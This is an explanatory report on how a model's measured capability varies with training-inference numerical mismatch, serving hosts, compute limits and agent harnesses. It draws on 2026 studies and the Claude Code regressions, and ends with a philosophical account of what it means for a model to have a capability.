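Reinforcement learning usually runs the network in two programs at once. An *inference engine*, much like a serving stack, generates answers. A *training engine* recalculates the probability of each token in those answers and updates the weights. Generating text takes most of the computing. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated answers and the other 768 did the training.

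The two programs load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities they gave to the same tokens. The average difference was small, but for some tokens it reached 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability close to 1 and the other gave it a probability close to 0. In some places, the most likely token also differed between the two programs.

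The training engine is therefore learning from answers that it would not have generated with quite the same frequency. A standard correction uses the *importance ratio*:

k = p / q

The inference engine gave the token probability q, and the training engine gives it probability p. The software multiplies the token's contribution to the update by k = p/q. If the inference engine picks a token twice as often as the training engine would, k is 1/2, so each appearance counts half as much. On average the bias cancels, because q × (p/q) = p.

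That works for a single token, given the text before it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the ratio doesn't correct for the probability of having reached that text. Correcting for the whole answer would mean multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and the product can become enormous, especially when small errors are systematic. Suppose the logarithms of p and q differ by 0.001 at each of 10,000 tokens. If every difference has the same sign, the product can reach e^10, or about 22,000. If the signs are random, most of the differences cancel, and the product is typically within about 10% of 1.

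Thinking Machines found that its reinforcement learning became unstable without a correction for the difference between the two programs. Importance weighting helped to stabilise training, and it was also stable when the programs agreed exactly.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes the instability to an optimisation failure that develops during training, and disputes that the mismatch is mainly a fixed numerical defect. It argues that noisy updates and changes in the network make the two programs diverge further. It proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which it found to be an early sign of instability. In its experiments, this reduced the mismatch and gave better peak results than importance weighting. The two explanations are compatible, since rounding could start a divergence that unstable training then enlarges. But if *Beyond Precision* is right, more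 precise arithmetic alone may not prevent the instability.

### What Microsoft AI did about it

Microsoft AI's experience gives some support to both explanations. Early in its reinforcement learning work, small numerical differences sometimes accumulated until a training run collapsed. Restoring a snapshot from just before the collapse often didn't help, because the instability had already been in the weights for many steps. The engineers instead collected reasoning from the failed run, fine-tuned an earlier network on it, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. They found that about a million examples were enough to match the performance of the network that had produced them.

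To prevent further collapses, they made the two programs agree more closely in several ways:

- Both used bf16, which gave smaller differences and more stable training than the lower-precision formats they tried.
- The training engine reused the inference engine's choices of experts, so a near tie could not send a token to different experts in the two programs.
- The training engine also reused the top-p shortlist from each step. Without this, training could diverge within a few steps.

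They also capped extreme ratios and slightly lowered the learning rate for longer answers. Because they used both kinds of remedy, their later success does not settle the dispute.

The mismatch between the two programs also influenced what the engineers rewarded. As the allowed length of answers grew, the model began mixing foreign words into its reasoning, and these passages coincided with spikes in the mismatch. The engineers responded by rewarding reasoning in English, deducting 0.0025 from the reward for each non-English word, up to a maximum of 0.5. They later found that top-p sampling worked about as well at preventing stray foreign tokens. The model's habit of reasoning in English therefore came partly from an effort to keep the software stable, and the final weights retain whatever the model learned from that reward.

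Some of the gap between the two programs was deliberate. The inference engine received new weights only every five training updates, and the trainer accepted answers up to 40 updates old. Requiring fresh answers would have left many chips idle.

Microsoft AI went much further in pre-training, where two runs with the same hardware layout, settings and software produce weights that are identical to the last bit. This requires a fixed order for the data and for every sum, both within a chip and between chips. The engineers also turned off a networking feature that speeds up sums across chips, because it could change the results. These measures make training slower.

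When training is exactly reproducible, engineers can check whether a software change altered it at all, confirm that a restarted job is repeating its earlier steps exactly, and look for faulty chips that return wrong answers without reporting an error. But reproducibility doesn't remove luck from comparisons between designs. Repeating the same run gives the same result, lucky or not, and any change to the design can still send training down a slightly different path.

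### One open model, many hosts

When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can host it and sell access. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this with its Kimi K2 models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports significant differences between hosts in how well the models used tools, which also affected benchmark results. It says customers often choose a host for speed and price without noticing a loss of accuracy.

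EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and whether each call follows the required format. A call with a missing field may fail even if the model chose the right tool.

A difference in behaviour can come from something as ordinary as the *chat template*, which turns a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens that the network needs as input, including markers for each speaker and for the available tools. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on the open-source serving program vLLM, advises using only copies of Kimi K2 with updated templates. An old template changes the network's input even though the parameters are the same.

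Other faults show up only in long answers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* uses difficult competition mathematics to look for errors in the cache, where a server keeps earlier calculations for reuse. The same test can expose damage from *quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Moonshot says short benchmarks miss both problems, and it works with the developers of serving software to fix the causes.

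Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results because it competes with the hosts it tests and uses its own service as the standard. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an evaluation by Andon Labs as independent confirmation. Differences in tool calls are also weak evidence of how much a host's version differs on questions that need no tools.

### The computer that the agent works on

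A coding agent's score also depends on the memory, processors and time limits of the computer it uses, even if the network and serving stack stay the same.

Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that Anthropic's system treated the recommended memory and processing power as strict limits and stopped a task as soon as it exceeded them, while the leaderboard's system allowed temporary excess. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

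The company then ran the benchmark at six resource levels with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under strict limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the tasks. With three times the recommended resources, they ended 2.1%, but the score hardly improved, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution.

Removing the limits entirely cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than 2 points of the improvement would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the remainder to approaches that work only with generous resources. On one statistical task, for example, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science software, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch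 and stayed within the limit.

Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the test settings are published and match. It found that the effect had the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size, and it did not rigorously test other companies' models.

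Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It also hit its output-length limit and used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and they think it might have helped.

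Microsoft AI ignored the time limits when it tested MAI-Thinking-1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, to keep serving speed and infrastructure from affecting the result. But it compared the model's score of 46.0% with figures other developers had published from their own tests, including 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Memory limits of the kind Anthropic studied are unlikely to explain a gap that large, though a gap of two points would have been impossible to interpret.

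Infrastructure can even change which problems a model is tested on. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored anywhere from about 67% to 71% on all 500.

### Faults and choices

Someone who thinks of a model as a network with fixed abilities may reply that most of this is bad engineering. On this view, if a server sends a request to the wrong place, engineers should repair the server, and nobody should conclude that Claude temporarily became a different model.

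That seems right for bugs. Anthropic's engineers knew what the system was supposed to do and could identify and reverse departures from it. The same goes for a host with a broken cache or an outdated template. These cases matter to users, but they are only weak evidence against the idea that the network has stable abilities. Many numerical differences are also harmless, as with Feynman's two birthplaces, and averaging over repeated runs removes much of the remaining noise.

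Quantization is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because a host may choose it deliberately. A host that stores weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 needs less memory and can often serve more people on each chip. It may accept slightly worse answers in return, just as Microsoft AI accepted slower training in return for repeatability, and in that case there is no fault to repair. If the compression changes the stored parameters, the host is strictly speaking running a different network under the same name. Someone who believes a model's abilities are fixed can accept this, but must then admit that one name on a leaderboard may refer to several networks.

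The defender also cannot easily say that the real model is the one with exact arithmetic. Microsoft AI trained its network with a mixture of 8-, 16- and 32-bit operations, so rounding helped produce the weights. No one has ever run the network without rounding, and doing so might not give better answers.

Memory and time limits are also choices. Anthropic considers both tight and generous limits legitimate, since tight limits reward economical solutions and generous ones reward making full use of the machine. A model that does better under tight limits may do worse under generous ones, or the reverse, without either result being an error.

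As a practical compromise, Moonshot treats the behaviour of its own service as the standard and tests whether other hosts can reproduce it. This gives customers a definition of "the same model" that they can check, but the standard includes Moonshot's number formats, chat template and sampling settings as well as its weights.

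## What the harness does and how much it matters

Even when two hosts serve a model identically, two products built on it can give different results because each has its own harness.

### One turn of the loop

An agent's harness calls the network on every turn. The network has no memory between calls, so anything from an earlier turn that the harness leaves out of the text it sends can't affect the next reply.

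| Step | What the harness does | What the network sees |
|---|---|---|
| Build the context | Combines the system prompt, tool descriptions, task and history | The finished text, but nothing left out of it |
| Call the model | Sends the text, with settings such as a maximum reply length | The text; usually not the length limit |
| Parse the reply | Looks for tool calls in the expected format | Nothing |
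| Run the tool | Checks permissions, then runs the command | Nothing until the result comes back |
| Handle errors | Retries, gives up, or turns the error into a message | The message, if there is one |
| Compress the history | Shortens or drops old material | Only the shortened version |
| Stop or continue | Checks for a final answer and for limits on steps, time or cost | Nothing, unless the harness adds a warning |

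The text can be long before any work starts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the system prompt and tool descriptions at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The total was 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the network only a command line.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does a lot that the network doesn't see. Before the agent changes a file, the harness checks that the file is inside the project, that the agent has already read it, and that the permissions allow the change. If an action fails, the network gets the error as text and can try something else. The harness adds a reminder to change approach after five identical tool calls in a row, and it ends the run after eight identical failures.

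The same harness compresses the history in two stages. When the history reaches 60% of the usable *context window* (the most text the network can take in at once), the harness replaces bulky old tool outputs with short stubs. If the history still exceeds 85%, the harness calls the same network separately to summarise the oldest events, then replaces those events with the summary in later turns. The agent can retrieve the original outputs with a recall tool, but in 36 of the 64 test settings that offered this tool, no model used it.

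### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which changed the models' weights. Customers who called the models directly through the API were not affected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default even after Anthropic added notices about the setting. The company restored high effort on April 7.

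The second change, on March 26, had a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the history, so that later turns include the reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing earlier calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

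On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

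At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems users reported. The fault that deleted reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and benchmark runs don't normally pause that long. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the fault in most command-line sessions. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline.

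Anthropic quantified only one loss, a 3% drop on one evaluation. The incident is therefore better evidence that testing can miss a harmful harness change than that such changes have large effects on scores.

### Evidence of large effects

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set up the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) to compare agents under common conditions, and some of its gaps are very large. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent has to reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give these results for the same model:

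| Harness | Score of Opus 4.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's general-purpose harness | 33.3% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent, made for this benchmark | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the Claude Code result to the HAL team, which spent three days checking it. On the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the team says Claude Code's advantage was especially large after it corrected a few grading errors by hand. Claude Code helped the older Opus 4.1 less. That model scored 42.2% with it, the same as Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, and cost $332.

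Harnesses made for one benchmark usually beat HAL's general-purpose harness, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between two web-browsing agents whose accuracy differed by only two points, but one agent ran GPT-5 and the other ran Claude Sonnet 4, so the cost difference may not be due to the harness alone.

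Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It considers the harness the biggest influence on results in such tests.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed HAL's public data in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of a fixed level of performance about tenfold each year, so such a switch would reduce cost by as much as roughly two years of progress.

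They also checked whether models keep their ranking when the harness changes, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is (1 + τ)/2. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, τ was 0.17, so a pair kept its order about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. Rankings on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, mostly held up. The correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard was negative, but HAL lists only four models in Claude Code, far too few to rely on.

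Finally, they asked whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation in scores. A regression on the benchmark and the cost of the run explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model. This result depends heavily on the data. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, and most comparisons were with a single general-purpose harness. Some of the specialised harnesses may also suit their benchmark too closely to be useful elsewhere. The regression also holds cost fixed, so it measures how much accuracy a given sum of money buys. A harness can do well on that measure without helping the model solve more tasks.

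A harness's measured benefit also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their harnesses would look very good beside a model with no tools. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) uses such a baseline. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% when called directly, and harnesses written by other AI models raised its average by 27.5 points. With the best harness, the small model beat the full GPT-5.4 running without one on every benchmark. These results don't show how much two reasonable harnesses would differ.

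### Evidence of small effects

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It mostly uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct repeats a simple cycle of acting and looking at the result. Triframe calls the model several times before each action to get advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. Some people suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using commercial products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These products have much more elaborate prompts, and their makers tune them for their own models.

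In February 2026, METR reported a direct comparison of harnesses. It repeatedly resampled its results at random and counted how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The commercial products may have been at some disadvantage because they are meant for users who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also says that its adaptations of both products were rough. A shortage of tokens does not seem to have limited performance, since quadrupling the budget barely changed the Claude Code result.

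In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, with OpenCode using the most and Goose the least.

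I would not read that 40 literally, a careful reader might say, and the paper's own averages give the reason.

Goose with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus averages about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's count may leave out repeated text, since a harness that resends its instructions and the history every turn could hardly use so few tokens. Vats and Golev used each harness's own totals, and they mention differences in accounting as a possible cause of the gap.

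A single run of each model and harness combination can't separate the harness's effect from chance. Liu and Han therefore reran the same model in the same harness and used the difference between runs as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13%. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

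They ran four of the models on a larger set of about 445 tasks. Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though their instructions are of very different lengths. For individual models, eight of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses were within 5 points. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

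*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses and found that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These results seem to contradict Gundlach and colleagues' regression, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* counted solved tasks in general coding harnesses, while Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given cost and included many specialised harnesses.

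Nearly everyone finds that harnesses affect cost, but the size of the effect varies. Liu and Han calculated costs from the developers' list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was under 10%. A short system prompt does not guarantee a low cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there and only 104 in Claude Code. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work rather than programming, the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

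### Running out of room

The size of the context window can turn a small harness effect into a large one. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. In the plain configuration, the history grew until it filled the window, which ended the run even if the repair was unfinished. The managed configuration shortened older tool results once the text filled half the window, but always kept the newest four in full. It also stepped in when the agent kept repeating a failing command.

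Lewis ran the same open model, Qwen3.6, on the same 169 tasks with windows of three sizes:

| Context window in tokens | Tasks solved, plain | Tasks solved, managed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The managed configuration solved two-thirds more tasks with the smallest window but made no difference with the largest. Three other models also solved more tasks with the managed configuration in the smallest window. Lewis ran each combination only once and did not test the shortening separately from the other changes. The managed runs also took about twice as many turns in total, mainly because they didn't end when the window filled up.

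Fan and colleagues found the same trend with four other models. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the history raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token one. Without management, 79% of runs overflowed the smaller window and 9% overflowed the larger. Which method the harness used to shorten the history made little difference to the success rate.

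### Working harnesses and broken ones

These results suggest that a harness mainly needs to provide usable tools, read the network's replies and stay within the context window. Failing at any of these can make the success rate collapse, but once a harness does all three, further refinement may change the rate very little.

The clearest support comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to a set of 350 software repairs in two ways. With a bare connection, the agent had to write its changes as a patch, a text format in which a wrong line number can make the whole repair unusable. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied. With a full connection, the agent edited the files and the benchmark's software extracted the changes. The same model then solved 71.2% of the tasks. Most of the 52-point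 difference came from whether the agent's changes were submitted in a usable format.

Other large gaps also come from identifiable faults. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues found that in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In one such case, the benchmark's instructions called for a blank answer if agents found nothing, while the harness's instructions called for an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation, which counted as a wrong answer.

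When a harness has no such fault, changing it seems to alter outcomes about as often as rerunning the test does. Lewis compared the plain configuration with mini-SWE-agent on 500 tasks, using GPT-5.5 in both. The outcomes differed on 12.4% of tasks, close to the 13% that Liu and Han saw between reruns, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

The pattern is less clear in another test, in which Zheng and colleagues ran each of seven harnesses three times with each of three models, using the full connection. The gap between the best and worst harness was about 10 points for two of the models and 24 for the weakest. Without GenericAgent and a variant developed from it, the gaps were 4, 6 and 10 points. GenericAgent cost far less to run ($86 with GLM 5.1, compared with $338 for OpenClaw), so its low scores may reflect lower spending rather than a fault. Hermes Agent beat OpenClaw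 by 1.9 points with every model, which looks like a small but general advantage.

The gap of nearly 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard is harder to explain, because CORE-Agent was made for that benchmark and was not obviously broken. We can attribute the gap to a fault in CORE-Agent only if someone can find the fault without looking at the score. Otherwise the explanation is circular, since the low score would be the only evidence of a fault.

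### Whether stronger models need less help

Weaker models seem to benefit more from a good harness. Zheng and colleagues measured the largest gaps with their weakest model, and Epoch AI also reports larger effects on weaker models. A ceiling effect may explain part of this. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the tasks in Liu and Han's larger set, which leaves little room for one harness to outperform another.

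Fan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that some features that help a weak model only add overhead for a strong one. They compared three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model. Asking the smallest model to keep a written plan raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the largest model, planning lowered the rate by 2 points, which was not a significant difference, but cut the cost by 30%. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files also helped the smallest model, which solved only 10.2% of the tasks with a command line alone. The largest model did 3.6 points better with just the command line, at about half the cost.

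But a bad harness can also hurt a strong model more than a weak one. With a 32,000-token window and no management of the history, the largest Nemotron solved 6.4% of the tasks and the smallest solved 9.4%. With management, the largest solved between 51% and 58% and the smallest between 21% and 24%, so testing only the unmanaged version would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Larger context windows make that failure less common, but people also give stronger models longer tasks, which can fill a larger window. Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models might build whatever tools they need and make elaborate harnesses unnecessary, but they think harnesses are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more important. Settling the question would require following a fixed set of harnesses through several generations of models, on tasks that grow as the models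 improve, and nobody has done this yet.

### Models trained in their own harness

A developer can also adapt the model to the harness through training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models before and after fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models below learned from recordings of agents working in a harness called OpenHands. The figures are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

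| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuned version (SWE-Lego) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned version (Nebius) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego fell to 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to the conventions of its training harness, especially the way it plans its work. That seems right but incomplete, because both fine-tuned models still beat their originals everywhere except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. Most of what they learned carried over to other harnesses, though some habits did not.

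The training method may also matter. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one fine-tuned model produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time in an unfamiliar harness. A version of the same model trained in the paper's synthetic environments did so 83.9% of the time.

Frontier developers are well placed to match a model to its harness. Anthropic tunes Claude Code before each model release, and Gundlach and colleagues speculate that it could also train Claude inside Claude Code, improving each to suit the other. Outside companies could not easily copy the combination, and they might get worse results from each new Claude model in their own harnesses. The combination would have a security benefit, because someone who stole only the weights would not get the model's full performance.

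Apart from the CORE-Bench result, published comparisons so far show little sign that a model does better in its own developer's harness. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. When Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in seven harnesses, DeepSeek's own came fourth. Training data may be one reason. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company trains on imitations of a wide range of real tools, including their input formats and behaviour.

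If developers start to match models and harnesses more closely, fair comparisons will become harder. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding the most a model can do. A standard harness is fair only if no model has trained in it, or in something very similar, much more than the others.

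## Whose capability it is: the network's, the harness's or the pair's

Comparing models is a different aim from finding the most that one model can do, and choosing a test for either requires some account of what it means for a model to have a capability.

Philosophers usually treat an ability as a *disposition*, a fact about what something would do in the right circumstances. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble even though none of it is dissolving. Similarly, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it tried, under stated conditions. Most disagreements about what a model "can" do come from not specifying the conditions or whether the system is the network alone or the network with its harness.

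### Success when it tries

People constantly make claims about what models can do, but Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that nobody had examined what such claims mean. They argue that a tester has to fix a range of questions and a standard of success before testing such a claim. They then propose a conditional analysis. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever aiming at the task best explains that output. Background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software.

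The word "reliably" rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It could produce the right answer to any question, yet it has almost no real abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by counting a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success within a computing budget reaches a threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. These definitions are easier to apply because they leave out the condition about trying, but they would count a model that always refuses to write malware as unable to write it.

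Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for "trying", which here doesn't imply a will or a purpose. If a model is trying to add when it answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24 but stay the same when "+" is replaced with "plus". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is still correct but no longer changes with the numbers, so the model is not adding.

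They acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The test also can't separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

This analysis separates three things that a benchmark score mixes together. Ignoring accidental successes,

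P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The left side is *performance* in a particular test. P(attempt) is *propensity*, or how often the model attempts the task. The last term, measured under conditions that suit the model, is the evidence of capability. Suppose a model attempts 2% of requests for a phishing email and 90% of its attempts are convincing, so it scores 1.8%. If a cleverly worded prompt raises the attempt rate to 80%, the score rises to 72% with no change in what the model can do.

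Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to interpret common techniques. They argue that reinforcement learning from human preferences mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, without much changing how often its attempts succeed. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by showing the model which task to attempt, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

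Harding and Sharadin's analysis could credit a model with an ability even after training has ensured that no prompt could make it attempt the task, because the model might still succeed if it tried. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the attempt be available to the model, which they would measure by the probability of the relevant outputs.

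The phrase "some set of background conditions" also means that one good prompt can show that a model has a capability, while a thousand failed prompts can't strictly show that it lacks one.

### Four hard cases

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that its parameters and architecture compute, which this report calls the network. They treat everything else as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention and suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed in all its evaluations. If the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they would call the network and software together a new model.

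A network with no sampling procedure computes a score for every possible next token but never writes anything, so it cannot complete a task. It still seems to have capabilities, because a few lines of code that pick the highest-scoring token would let it answer questions, and those lines contain no knowledge of the subject. The ability to answer was in the network, in the sense that nothing else in the system could have supplied it.

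That suggests asking what a replacement for any given part of a system would have to be able to do. If someone pairs UNIFORM with a program that keeps drawing answers from it until one is correct, the pair will eventually pass any arithmetic test. But the program must be able to do arithmetic to recognise correct answers, while dice could replace UNIFORM.

A more ordinary example is a network that uses a calculator. Asked for 4,871 × 9,236, the network writes a call to the calculator and copies the result, 44,988,556, into its reply. The answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording, so the pair passes the behavioural test for multiplication. A replacement for the calculator would have to multiply, whereas a replacement for the network would have to recognise that the question calls for multiplication and enter the right numbers. The conditional analysis, taken literally, is therefore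 too generous to the network, because it would count reliable success with a calculator as the network's own ability to multiply. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about what a person can do *using* a model from claims about the model, and we can similarly say that the network can multiply using a calculator.

When the harness already contains the answer, attribution seems easy because changing the question reveals that the answer was supplied, as with the prompt that dictates 57. Real harnesses rarely supply the answer so directly. A harness for repairing software might contain separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. Those prompts contain some knowledge of how to repair software, but the network still has to find and fix each bug. Testing the pair on new kinds of task would show whether the harness contains a generally useful procedure or advice that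 fits only one benchmark. Even narrow help can be valuable. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who has memorised which vases in a particular set are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but he could work for an auctioneer who sells only those vases.

Capability is hardest to attribute when a model has been trained inside one harness, because the training changes the weights. SWE-Lego, a model fine-tuned in OpenHands, did badly in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls. A program could translate those calls without being able to solve coding tasks itself, so it's fair to say that SWE-Lego still had an ability that OpenCode hid. The Nebius model's 29-point loss in mini-SWE-agent is harder to interpret, because part of what the model learned may have been how to use OpenHands' particular tools, a skill with no use elsewhere. *Harness or Model?* (2026)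 sets out a design that could measure such effects in commercial models. It runs Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each in the developer's own harness and in a neutral one, and tests whether the advantage of the developer's harness differs between the two companies.

### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They reason that because a network has no memory between calls, recovering from an error made ten steps earlier depends on the harness as well as the network. In May 2026 they tested the claim with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running every combination twice.

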